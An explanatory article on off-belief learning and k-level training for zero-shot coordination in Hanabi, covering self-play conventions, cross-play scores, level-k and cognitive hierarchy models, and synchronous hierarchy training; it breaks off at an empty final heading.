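# Off-belief learning and k-level training: grounding coordination in shared information

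## Conventions, grounded information and the game of Hanabi

Off-belief learning and k-level training are methods for training artificial agents to cooperate with partners they have never met. Both are forms of multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error which actions earn reward. Agents that learn together usually settle on private signals, which fail with any partner from outside the group. Both methods try to prevent this by controlling how much an agent infers from its partner's actions. Most of the research uses the card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on their partners for hints.

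Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, illustrate the problem with one hint. A partner points at a card and reveals that it is green. Because the rules do not allow false hints, the player now knows that the card is green, whatever the partner's reasons for the hint. This is grounded information, which an action or observation reveals by the rules alone, whatever policy the partner follows. If the two players have agreed to name a card's colour only when the card is ready to play, the hint also tells the player that the card is playable. That extra meaning comes from a convention, a regularity that makes an action mean more than the rules alone make it reveal. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, take the idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who saw a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination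 problem with several workable answers.

A player who takes "green" to mean "playable" will eventually play the wrong card if their partner names colours for some other reason. Conventions also build on one another. Once both players expect a hinted card to be played, leaving it in the hand can signal that something else is more urgent, and a partner who missed the first convention cannot understand the second.

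Conventions aren't bad in themselves. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) observe in *The Hanabi Challenge* that people start using them in their first game. Beginners hint at playable cards, and they confidently play cards they can only partly identify because a partner would be unlikely to have pointed to them otherwise. A stranger could reconstruct that reasoning. Conventions become a problem when they have no reasoning behind them, and the standard way of training cooperative agents produces many of this kind.

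### Why self-play leads to arbitrary conventions

Self-play means training or testing a team whose members trained together or share one policy. It has produced superhuman programs for chess, go and poker. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, it does not matter which of several optimal policies training finds, because all of them do equally well against an optimal opponent. Cooperative games lack this property. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two robots that must avoid a collision. They can both swerve left or both swerve right, and either solution works perfectly. Self-play picks one of the two at random, so robots from separate training runs crash half the time when they are paired.

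*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same difficulty with a lever game. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and one is worth 0.9. A team trained by self-play learns to choose the same 1-point lever and scores 1 every time. Two agents from separate training runs have a 1 in 9 chance of having learned the same lever, so they score about 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 if both chose the 0.9-point lever, but self-play doesn't select it because it is slightly worse for a team that can coordinate during training.

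Self-play has a strong tendency to produce arbitrary conventions, but they are not inevitable, and the strength of the tendency depends on the training settings. In *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) rewarded agents for keeping their choices fairly random during training, then had them always take their most favoured action afterwards. With a large enough reward for randomness, standard training often produced policies that treat interchangeable options alike and do well with partners from other runs. They also give examples of problems in which this method cannot find the best such policy.

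Conventions can also arise without self-play. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave language models a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light to tell the other player which it is. The models had no training on the game and were instructed to play in a way that would succeed with independent partners. In one failed round, Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" for the cat, but GPT-5.2 read it as the dog and called this the natural convention.

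### The decision problem in notation

Researchers model such games as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each moment the world is in some state s, which in Hanabi covers both hands, the order of the deck and everything on the table. Each player receives only a partial observation o of this state. Players choose actions a, the rules determine the next state, sometimes with an element of chance, and the team receives a shared reward. In the games discussed here, players act one at a time.

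A player's action-observation history, written τ, is everything that player has observed and done up to a given moment. A policy π maps a history to an action or to probabilities over actions, so π(a | τ) is the probability of action a after history τ. Players need the history rather than a single observation because a hint from five turns ago may still matter.

Let A and B stand for two teams from independent training runs, and let J(A, B) be the average total reward when a member of A takes the first seat and a member of B the second. Team A's self-play score is J(A, A). The cross-play score of the pair averages over the two seatings:

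XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A, B) + J(B, A)]

Cross-play by default pairs runs of the same algorithm. To score an algorithm, researchers train several runs and average the score over all pairs of different runs. A large drop in score from self-play to cross-play is the usual sign that each run has developed its own conventions.

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of designing a training method whose independently trained agents work well together when they first meet. In the Other-Play paper, Hu and colleagues asked which learning rule separate designers, such as rival makers of self-driving cars, should all adopt if they cannot coordinate on finished policies. In their version of the problem, the designers could share the rule but no labels for actions or observations, so they could not simply agree that everyone would pull lever three. Treutlein and colleagues later proved that an optimal method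 for this version still has to break some ties arbitrarily, even though the problem was meant to rule out such choices. They proposed that designers share only high-level ideas, with no common code, parameters or random seeds.

Researchers usually test by running one program several times from different random seeds, and almost never use separately written programs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked this shortcut by varying the implementation as well as the seed, and found no meaningful difference in cross-play. They tested one method, Other-Play, in the game Yokai, so whether the result holds for off-belief learning is still open.

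*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes zero-shot coordination, where partners have trained with the same algorithm, from the broader problem of ad hoc teamplay, where they may come from anywhere. Play with people is a form of ad hoc teamplay.

### Why a belief needs an assumption about the partner

A belief is a probability distribution over the hidden state, given a player's history and an assumption about how others have acted. The assumption is easy to overlook, yet without it the belief has no definite value. Write h for the hidden cards in a player's own hand and π(a | h) for the probability that the partner takes action a when the hand is h. Bayes' rule then gives

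P(h | a) ∝ P(h) × π(a | h)

and the partner's policy sits in the formula.

The probability that a hinted card is playable depends on how the partner is assumed to choose hints. Suppose that nobody has played a card yet, that the partner holds no green cards, and that the hint "green" identifies exactly one card in the player's hand. The deck has ten green cards, three of which are 1s, and only a 1 is playable at the start. If the partner names colours without regard to rank, the card is playable with probability 3/10. If the partner names colours only for playable cards, the probability is 1. If the partner is three times as likely to name the colour of a playable card as of an unplayable one, the probability is 9/(9 + 7) = 9/16. The hint and the visible cards are the same in all three cases, and the rules give no reason to prefer one answer over another.

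A wrong assumption about how partners play can lead to a contradiction, not just skewed probabilities. Bard and colleagues describe SmartBot, a hand-written Hanabi program that draws inferences by assuming everyone else follows SmartBot's rules too. With other partners, it can conclude that one of its cards has no possible identity.

One option is to draw no inference from the partner's choices. According to *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026), this is correct when the partner's choice depends on the hidden cards only through the response that the rules attach to it, such as which cards a hint touches. A partner who picks one of the player's cards at random and names its colour or rank meets this condition. A partner who picks at random among all legal hints does not quite meet it, because nobody may name a colour or rank that the hand lacks, so the number of legal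 hints depends on the hand. Purely grounded belief therefore also rests on an assumption, though a very weak one. Off-belief learning makes the assumption explicit by computing beliefs as if a fixed, known policy had produced all past actions, while k-level training starts from a random partner and builds up from there.

### The rules of two-player Hanabi

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Both players hold five cards facing outwards, so each sees the partner's hand but not their own. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. The players share eight hint tokens and three lives.

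On each turn a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint. This costs one token. The player names a colour or a rank that occurs in the partner's hand and points out every card that matches.
- Discard a card. This recovers one token, and the player draws a replacement. Players may not discard while the team has all eight tokens.
- Play a card. If it is the next card its colour needs, it joins the stack, and completing a stack with a 5 recovers a token. If it does not fit, the card is lost and so is a life. Either way the player draws a replacement.

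The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck has run out and each player has had one last turn. The team scores one point per card on the stacks, for a maximum of 25. Losing all three lives, which researchers call "bombing out", gives a score of zero. Some studies, including the test with human players in the Other-Play paper, instead let the team keep the points it had when it bombed out, so scores from different studies are not always comparable.

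A player can learn a lot from grounded information. Each hint also rules out possibilities for the cards it does not touch, and counting visible cards rules out more. Fukushima and colleagues give the example of a card that hints have narrowed to red or blue and to ranks 2 to 5. The red stack is at 1 and the blue stack is at 3, and one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3 is visible in the partner's hand or among the discards. That leaves eight possible cards: one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one blue 2, two blue 4s and one blue 5. Only the red 2 and the blue 4s are playable, so playing the card succeeds with probability 3/8. A player who does so anyway is either gambling or relying on something the hints did not literally reveal.

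Players have too few hints to settle every such case. Bard and colleagues count at most 29 in a game: the eight initial tokens, up to 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. The team wants to play 25 cards, and fully identifying a card often takes two hints, one for colour and one for rank. Because hints are scarce, teams do better when each one conveys more than its literal content, which is why self-play in Hanabi produces conventions so readily.

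The best-known example of conventions failing between separately trained agents comes from the 2020 Other-Play paper. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then a leading self-play method for Hanabi, and paired them with one another. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. One agent named a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but an agent from another run responded to the same hint by playing the second. The twelve agents differed in network design as well as random seed, so their cross-play score is not directly comparable with scores from runs that differ only in seed.

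### Partners that recur in the tests

That same paper proposed Other-Play as a remedy. Other-Play is a form of self-play in which each agent sees the five colours under its own random relabelling in each training game. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, count 120 such relabellings, all of which leave the game unchanged. The relabelling removes any convention that singles out one colour, since "red" for one agent may be "blue" for the other. It does not remove conventions that treat all colours alike, and one of the resulting agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

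Three further partners appear in the tests of both off-belief learning and k-level training. Rank Bot is an Other-Play agent that signals a playable card by naming its rank. If the red 1 and red 2 are on the table and its partner has just drawn a red 3, it hints "3", and the partner is supposed to play the card. Color Bot would hint "red" in the same position, because its designers gave it an extra reward for colour hints early in training. Clone Bot is a human proxy, an agent that stands in for people in tests, and was trained to imitate players on the website Board Game Arena. Hu and colleagues report in the off-belief learning paper that it was trained on 240,954 two-player games, while Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, report 208,974, which suggests that the name covers two slightly different bots.

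## How many steps people reason about each other

Standard game theory predicts a Nash equilibrium, in which every player correctly anticipates what the others will do and responds as well as possible. People who are new to a game often play quite differently. Behavioural economists explain this with level-k and cognitive-hierarchy models, in which players need not anticipate each other correctly. Each player reasons a limited number of steps, starting from an imagined player who does not think about others at all. Cui and colleagues took the structure of their training methods for Hanabi from these models.

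The economist John Maynard Keynes described this kind of reasoning in 1936, when he compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest. A reader can pick their own favourites, the faces they expect others to like, or the faces they expect others to expect others to like. Keynes believed that some people carry this reasoning to the fourth or fifth degree and beyond.

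### Two models of limited reasoning

Both models start with a level-0 player, who follows a fixed rule without forming any belief about others. The rule is usually to choose each option with equal probability. In the level-k model, a level-1 player plays the best response to level 0, a level-2 player plays the best response to level 1, and so on. Each player above level 0 therefore believes that everyone else is exactly one level below.

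Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, instead let each player believe in a mixture of all the lower levels. They assume that the share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

Here τ is the average level in the population. A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the groups below but does not imagine that anyone else reasons as far. For each lower level h, the player believes that its share is

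g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)]

and best-responds to that mixture. Camerer and colleagues chose the Poisson form because the ratio f(k)/f(k−1) equals τ/k, which shrinks as k grows. This fits the idea that each further step puts more strain on working memory, so fewer people take it.

The level-k and cognitive hierarchy models agree at level 1, where the only lower level is level 0, but differ at higher levels. In a cognitive hierarchy, high-level players have nearly correct beliefs because the mix of lower levels they assume covers almost the whole population, so one more step of reasoning changes little. In the level-k model, a level-10 player thinks everyone else is at level 9, when almost nobody is. Camerer and colleagues report that the level-k model nevertheless fits experimental data about as well as their cognitive hierarchy model.

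The standard illustration is a guessing game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, because any higher common guess gives each player a reason to go lower. In the level-k model, a level-0 player picks at random, averaging 50. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and picks two-thirds of it, 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to pick 33.3 and picks 22.2.

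In a cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5, a level-2 player believes that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1, in proportion to f(0) = 0.223 and f(1) = 0.335. The player therefore expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 26.7. The table continues the calculation for one more level. Like the examples above, it leaves out the small effect of a player's own guess on the average.

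| Level | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in a cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | Share of players, τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average | 22% |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33% |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 | 25% |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 | 13% |

Level-k guesses fall towards 0 as players reason through more steps. Guesses in this cognitive hierarchy level off at about 22, because the population's average guess is about 33.5 and a player who knew that would guess two-thirds of it. Someone who reasons all the way to the equilibrium and guesses 0 would usually lose.

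### What people do in guessing games

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran this game with groups of 15 to 18 people, who played four rounds for a prize of 20 German marks per round. Each group had to aim for a half, two-thirds or four-thirds of the average. The average first guess was about 27 with a target of a half, 37 with two-thirds and 60 with four-thirds, so people were responding to the target rather than guessing at random. Nobody in the half or two-thirds groups chose 0.

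Nagel then checked whether first guesses clustered around the numbers predicted for each level. With both targets, almost half of the guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 prediction, and only 6% to 10% were at level 3 or higher. The clustering was stronger than chance would produce, but about 40% of the guesses in the two-thirds groups were not near any of the predictions for levels 0 to 3.

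Guesses dropped over the next three rounds, but Nagel found that players were not learning to reason more deeply. The most common depth stayed at two steps when measured from the previous round's average instead of from 50. A simpler rule accounted for 73% of the changes: people who had aimed too high relative to the last average aimed lower next time, and people who had aimed too low aimed higher.

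A single guess of 33 is weak evidence about how someone thinks, so later experiments tried to infer each person's reasoning from many games. Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players Models of Other Players*, used two-player games with three options each. They looked for five types of player with limited rationality, who differed in how they modeled other people and how well they chose the best option given that model. According to Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, Stahl and Wilson's subjects played twelve of these games without feedback, and there was little evidence of a further type who correctly anticipates everyone, including others of the same type.

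Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) designed games in which players are very unlikely to match a level's prediction by chance, and Georganas and colleagues describe the design and reuse some of the games. Two players each pick a number from an allowed range. Each also has a target, and earns more the closer their number is to their target times the other player's number. In one game, a player with a range of 100 to 500 and a target of 0.7 faces a player with a range of 300 to 900 and a target of 1.3. A level-1 player in the first role expects the opponent to average 600 and picks 0.7 × 600 = 420. A level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent to pick 1.3 × 300 = 390, and so picks 0.7 × 390 = 273. A level-3 player picks 382, and the equilibrium choice is 210.

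Across the 16 games in the original experiment, 48.9% of choices exactly matched the prediction for level 1, 2 or 3 or for equilibrium. Costa-Gomes and Crawford also recorded which of the game's parameters each subject looked up, which gave them evidence of the reasoning as well as the choice. The experiment is probably the best evidence that some people reason the way the level-k model describes. But the subjects had received long instructions and passed a test in which they worked out best responses for themselves and their opponents. When Georganas and colleagues used shorter instructions and no such test, only 14.2% of choices in six of the games were exact matches, though this was still far above the 0.7% expected from random choice. The lower rate suggests that much of the original fit came from teaching people to think in best responses.

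Camerer and colleagues looked at whole populations instead of individuals. In 24 sets of guessing-game data, their estimates of τ had a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. (Their introduction gives 1.61 as the median, but it is the mean of the values in their table.) The estimates vary widely:

- Company chief executives: 1.0
- People in their eighties: 1.1
- American high-school students: 1.6
- Portfolio managers: 2.8
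- Game theorists: 3.7

Across 60 estimates from other kinds of game, the median was 1.55 steps, and the middle half ran from 0.98 to 2.21. Camerer and colleagues proposed 1.5 as a reasonable value for predicting behaviour in new games. Their model fitted all five of these further data sets better than Nash equilibrium did. It failed badly in three of Stahl and Wilson's games, where many people chose the equilibrium option even though no number of steps from random play leads to it.

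### Depth depends on who the others are

A low guess requires both the ability to reason several steps and the belief that others will too. A player who could reason five steps should still guess about 33 if the others are choosing at random. In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) separated ability from belief by telling 329 undergraduates different things about their opponents. In one condition, students played the two-thirds game against each other in groups of eight. In another, each student faced seven economics graduate students with training in such games, and in a third, each faced seven computers that picked numbers at random.

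The average guess was 35.1 against other undergraduates and 28.6 against the graduate students. Against the computers, any student who could reason one step ahead should have chosen a number near 32, and 49% chose between 30 and 37. The rest apparently did not find the best response even though they knew exactly how their opponents would play. Many of them would not have been classified as level 0 under Nagel's method, which requires a guess between 45 and 50.

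A fourth group of 54 students made eight guesses each, against opponents that ranged from seven computers to seven graduate students. As graduate students replaced computers, the average guess fell from 38.6 to 30.8 and the estimate of τ doubled from 0.81 to 1.62. Guesses fell steadily for only 43% of the students, from 34.3 on average to 16.2. Another 44% changed their guesses in no consistent direction and stayed around 45 whatever the mix of opponents.

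The same student can therefore appear to be at level 1 in one group and level 3 in another. A level estimated from someone's choices describes how they responded to particular opponents, and they may be able to reason much more deeply. So an agent trained to suit people at one estimated level may not suit the same people once their view of the agent changes.

### Does a person have a level?

Levels are also unstable for reasons other than people's expectations about their opponents. Georganas and colleagues tested whether 116 students kept the same level across games when facing a randomly chosen opponent. Six of the ten games were the two-person guessing games described above. The other four were "undercutting" games, in which players pick a whole number and usually win by choosing one less than the opponent. In the simplest of these, level 1 picks 4, level 2 picks 3, level 3 picks 2 and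 equilibrium players pick 1.

Levels were fairly stable across the undercutting games. A student had the same level in two of them 57.6% of the time, compared with 26.3% if levels were drawn at random for each game. Levels matched 34.7% of the time in the guessing games, barely above the 31.1% expected from random draws. Levels were not stable between the two families of games, as 27.3% of students had the same level in both, slightly fewer than expected by chance. Tests of intelligence, memory and the ability to read emotions generally did not predict students' levels.

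Georganas and colleagues conclude that stepwise reasoning is one of several mental shortcuts, which some games prompt and others do not. They also point out a statistical problem with their method, which, like many in this field, allows for errors by assuming that people make a mistake less often the more it lowers their expected payoff. A level-1 player expects opponents to choose at random, so most mistakes seem to lower the payoff only slightly, and the model can count a wide range of choices as level 1. Level 1 would usually look like the most common type even in randomly generated data.

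Other evidence suggests that people's levels are more stable. Stahl and Wilson classed 35 of 48 subjects as stable between two sets of games, although they required only that a subject's original type have at least a 15% probability in the second set. Camerer told Georganas and colleagues that, in another experiment with 22 games, people's average level in the first half explained 37% of the variation in the second half.

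One reply to the objection is that levels should be expected to change. In Alaoui and Penta's *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2014), a player takes a further step of reasoning only if the likely benefit outweighs the mental effort. Depth of reasoning then depends on the player's ability and the payoffs, and the model keeps it separate from the player's beliefs about the opponent's limits. Some of Camerer and colleagues' results fit this model. In one version of the guessing game, the estimate of τ was about twice as high when players could win $4 per round as when they could win $1, though only 14 people played for the higher stake.

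This reply preserves the idea of stepwise reasoning but makes it much less simple. If people's levels shift with stakes, difficulty and opponents, a person's level in one game predicts their play in another only when those shifts are predictable. The population averages are more reliable than the individual classifications. In October 2026, Fukushima and Puphal still summarised the usual finding as one to three steps, citing the experiments of 1995 and 2004. But they also found that depth of reasoning alone does not explain how people and trained agents differ in Hanabi.

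### The choice of level 0

All the predictions of these models depend on what level 0 does, which the theory does not specify. Georganas and colleagues point out that without restrictions on level 0, the level-k model can fit any data perfectly, because a researcher can set level 0 equal to whatever people did. Random play is a natural choice for level 0 when the options are numbers or unlabelled rows in a table, but it is less convincing when some options stand out.

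Hide-and-seek games show how hard it is to specify level 0. One player hides a prize behind one of several labelled doors, and the other wins by picking the same door. Crawford and Iriberri (2007) explained people's choices by assuming that level-0 players favour the doors that stand out. Wolff (2017) ran four experiments to measure which options people find salient. When any of these measurements was used as level 0, the model no longer explained people's choices. A modified version fit the hide-and-seek data, but neither version could explain behaviour in a game where both players win by choosing different options.

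Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior*, avoided measuring salience. They reasoned that if level 0 depends only on how the options look, it should be the same whether players are trying to match, to differ, or to hide and seek. They derived predictions that hold for any such level 0, tested them in all three kinds of game, and did not find the predicted behaviour.

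These results are evidence against level-k as a general account of how people respond to labels. They are a weaker objection to using it as a training method, because the designer chooses level 0 in advance and does not have to fit it to observed behaviour. That choice still matters a great deal, and agents that start from random play may ignore cues that people find obvious.

### From competition to coordination

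Most of this evidence comes from games in which people choose once, at the same time, and often compete for a prize. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey of the field, also makes its main claim about people's first responses to a game, which it concludes level-k and cognitive-hierarchy models often predict better than equilibrium does. Hanabi players, by contrast, share one goal, take many turns and learn from each other's actions, and they may well reason less deeply. Camerer and colleagues mention estimates of τ below 1 from unpublished data on signalling games, in which one player's choice reveals something about what that player knows. They suggest that working out what a choice reveals takes up memory that players would otherwise use for further steps.

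The models are useful in cooperative games with several equilibria. Equilibrium theory alone does not determine which one players will reach, but stepwise reasoning from a known level 0 often leads to a single answer. Camerer and colleagues work through the "stag hunt", in which each player chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option yields a payoff of 1 if everybody chooses it and 0 otherwise. The safe option always yields x, a payoff between 0 and 1.

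In a two-player game, a level-1 player thinks the other will take the risk with probability 1/2, and so takes it whenever x is below 1/2. With three players, two random opponents both take the risk only 1/4 of the time, so a level-1 player takes it only if x is below 1/4. All higher levels do the same as level 1. If x is 0.4, the model predicts that pairs will mostly cooperate and groups of three mostly will not, which agrees with experiments in which larger groups more often end up with the worse outcome. The players need no prior agreement, but their shared starting point can lead them to an equilibrium that is worse for everyone.

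Stepwise reasoning from random play does not solve every coordination problem. In the lever game from the previous section, each of the nine 1-point levers has an expected value of 0.1 against a random partner, and the 0.9-point lever has an expected value of 0.09. Level 1 therefore prefers the 1-point levers but has no reason to pick one over another. If it picks among them at random, level 2 faces the same nine-way tie, and so does every later level. The players never discover that they could coordinate by all choosing the 0.9-point lever. A shared level 0 prevents arbitrary choices only when one option is strictly better than the others.

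### Starting from literal meaning

Conversation is a form of cooperation in which the literal meaning of the words is an obvious candidate for level 0. The Rational Speech Acts model, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, starts from that meaning and describes how a listener can infer more from a remark by thinking about why the speaker chose it. Fukushima and Puphal note that hints in Hanabi are speech acts of this kind.

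The model has three basic steps, in which m is what the speaker wants to convey and u is what they say. A literal listener starts from prior probabilities P(m) and rules out everything that would make the remark false:

L0(m | u) ∝ P(m) if u is true of m, and 0 otherwise

A pragmatic speaker prefers remarks that would lead this listener to the right answer:

S1(u | m) ∝ L0(m | u)^α

The number α sets how strongly the speaker favours the most informative remark. As it grows, the speaker approaches an exact best response. A pragmatic listener then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the speaker's choice:

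L1(m | u) ∝ P(m) × S1(u | m)

Suppose a player holds one card, which is equally likely to be a red 1, a red 2 or a blue 1. Their partner can see the card, may name its colour or its rank, and wants only to help the player identify it. A literal listener who hears "red" gives the red 1 and the red 2 a probability of 1/2 each, and one who hears "2" knows that the card is the red 2.

With α = 1, the pragmatic speaker chooses hints with these probabilities:

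| Card | "red" | "blue" | "1" | "2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Red 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Blue 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

For the red 2, for instance, the literal listener picks the right card half the time after the hint "red" and every time after the hint "2". Scaling these values of 1/2 and 1 to add up to 1 gives probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3.

A pragmatic listener who hears "red" compares the 1/2 in the first row with the 1/3 in the second and concludes that the card is the red 1 with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 3/5. The red 1 is more likely because a speaker who saw the red 2 would probably have said "2". With α = 4, the probability rises to about 0.89. If the speaker always picks the most informative hint, the probability reaches 1, and a single hint identifies any of the three cards.

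This extra meaning is a convention in the sense used earlier, because the rules alone leave the red 2 possible. But two strangers could both infer it from the literal meanings and a belief that the other is trying to help. The same method can't give meaning to a signal that has no literal meaning. In the previous section's cat-and-dog game, if both animals are equally likely and using the light carries no penalty, the literal listener gives each animal a probability of 1/2 whether the light is on or off. The pragmatic speaker then has no reason to prefer one signal, and further steps of reasoning change nothing for either player.

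In the card example, a random level-0 partner leads to the same starting point as literal meaning. Each card allows two true hints, one for colour and one for rank, so a partner who picks between them at random says "red" with probability 1/2 for either red card. By Bayes' rule, a listener who hears "red" then considers the red 1 and the red 2 equally likely, as the literal listener does.

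## Training a hierarchy of best responses

In a guessing game, a level-1 player can calculate the best response with one line of arithmetic. Hanabi is far too large for that, so k-level training uses reinforcement learning to approximate the best response at each level. Cui and colleagues (NeurIPS 2021) start with a level-0 agent that picks uniformly at random from its legal moves, then train five levels above it.

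The hope is that two designers who start from the same random agent will end up with compatible level-5 agents. But this kind of reasoning failed in the lever game because of ties, and Hanabi also has many ties.

### How one level learns

Write π_k for the policy at level k. With J again standing for the average score of two policies together, each level approximately solves

π_k ≈ argmax over π of J(π, π_(k−1))

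If the partner's policy stays fixed, the learner can treat the partner as part of the game, and the problem becomes ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning. Cui and colleagues use deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates Q(τ, a), the total future reward a player can expect after history τ if they take action a and play well from then on. The agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate, but it also makes some random moves to discover alternatives, at rates from 10% in some training games to almost zero in others.

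The training program plays thousands of games at once and stores them. It then repeatedly draws 128 stored games and nudges the network's estimates towards the target

r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + γ³ max over a′ of Q(τ_(t+3), a′)

This is the reward from three steps of play plus the network's estimate of the reward that follows. The discount factor γ is 0.999, so later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

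Agents learn to infer the hidden cards by playing games, without computing beliefs explicitly. Across games where a level-k agent receives a hint a, each hand h occurs in proportion to P(h) × π_(k−1)(a | h), which is Bayes' rule from the first section with level k−1 as the partner. The agent therefore learns what level k−1's hints mean in practice. At level 1 the partner is random, so a hint reveals almost nothing beyond its literal content. According to Hu and colleagues, who tried the same approach earlier, level 1 learns to act on hinted facts, and level 2 can then learn to give useful hints.

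A level-0 partner plays randomly and ignores hints, so level 1's score doesn't depend on which card, colour or rank its hints name. Small errors in the estimated Q-values therefore determine which hint it gives, and these errors differ between training runs. Level 2 could learn to read the resulting habits as signals, so conventions could form at higher levels even though level 0 has none.

### Freezing each level or training all of them together

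The obvious way to build the hierarchy is to train one level at a time. When Cui and colleagues tested this, they trained each level for 24 hours, froze its policy, and then started training the next level with it.

Hu and colleagues had tried sequential training in the 2020 Other-Play paper and reported that it failed. They trained ten levels in each of three runs. Because a random partner quickly loses all three lives, they changed the training reward so that agents kept the points they had already earned. The average cross-play score was 6.1 points at level 5, 6.9 at level 9 and 2.1 at level 10. From level 5 onwards, odd levels did much better than even ones. This may be because odd levels learned mainly to act on hints and even levels mainly to give them, so two agents of the same level made a poor team. In hindsight, they found the failure unsurprising because the method can't solve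 the lever game either.

Cui and colleagues describe their sequential version as the same standard scheme, but it scored 17.2 points in cross-play at level 5. Neither paper isolates the cause of this 11-point difference.

Their main change was to train all the levels at once, which they call synchronous training. They took the idea from Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, who wanted to avoid long waits and agents that relearn basic skills from scratch at every level. In Hanabi the procedure works as follows:

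1. A central server stores a randomly initialised network for each level from 1 to 5.
2. One machine per level fetches its own network and a copy of the network one level below.
3. The machine plays games between the two and updates only its own level.
4. Every 50 gradient steps (updates of the network's weights), it sends its new weights to the server and fetches the partner's latest ones.
5. All the machines stop after 24 hours.

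Each level still gets 24 hours on one machine, so total computation is about the same, but the hierarchy is ready in one day instead of five.

Each level still influences only the levels above it. Level 3 adapts to level 2, but level 2 can't adapt to level 3 because it never trains with it. The difference is that a level's partner now changes while that level is training. Lanctot and colleagues used slightly outdated copies of partners in their system, and accepted what they saw as a loss of accuracy for the sake of speed. In Hanabi, training with partners that were still changing turned out to be an advantage.

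### How conventions form between frozen levels

To find out whether agents had learned private conventions, Cui and colleagues ran each kind of training five times with different random seeds. They then paired each level with the level below it, taken either from its own run or from the other runs. The average scores were:

| Level | Sequential: partner from own run | Sequential: partner from other runs | Synchronous: partner from own run | Synchronous: partner from other runs |
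|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 12.6 | 19.3 | 18.9 |
| 4 | 21.4 | 15.5 | 22.6 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 22.8 | 17.0 | 23.5 | 23.2 |

After sequential training, the level-5 agent scores 22.8 with the level-4 agent it trained with, but 17.0 with level-4 agents from other runs. These agents all learned by the same method from the same random starting point, so the drop must come from habits specific to each run. After synchronous training, the drop is only 0.3 points.

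The loss first appears at level 3, whose partner, level 2, is the first to learn to give hints on purpose. A level-1 agent that acts only on grounded information often needs to know both the colour and the rank of a card before playing it, and may not care which it hears first. Level 2 could therefore settle on naming colours first in one run and ranks first in another. A level-3 agent could then learn to read the first hint as "play this card", and would misread a partner from another run. Level 2 shows no visible loss, so any patterns it finds in level 1's accidental hints make little difference to its score.

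Most of the lost points come from games in which the team loses all its lives. Sequentially trained level-5 agents did so in 0.4% of games with level-4 agents from their own run and in 19.8% with level-4 agents from other runs. If the remaining games went as well as usual, this difference would account for about 4.4 of the 5.7 points lost. However, the 19.8% is very imprecise, with a reported error of ±18 percentage points. After synchronous training, the corresponding rates were 0.4% and 0.6%.

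Cui and colleagues also looked at the agents' Q-values at the moment they bombed out. In over 90% of cases, the agent had given a positive value to the fatal play and negative values to the safe moves, hinting and discarding. They conclude that the agents were in positions unlike any they had met in training, where their value estimates were unreliable. An agent that wrongly takes a hint to mean "play" would also value the play highly, but the negative values for safe moves are harder to explain by a misread hint than by unfamiliar positions. The two problems can also make each other worse, since a misread hint leads to positions that neither player has seen before.

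### Why self-play scores mislead here

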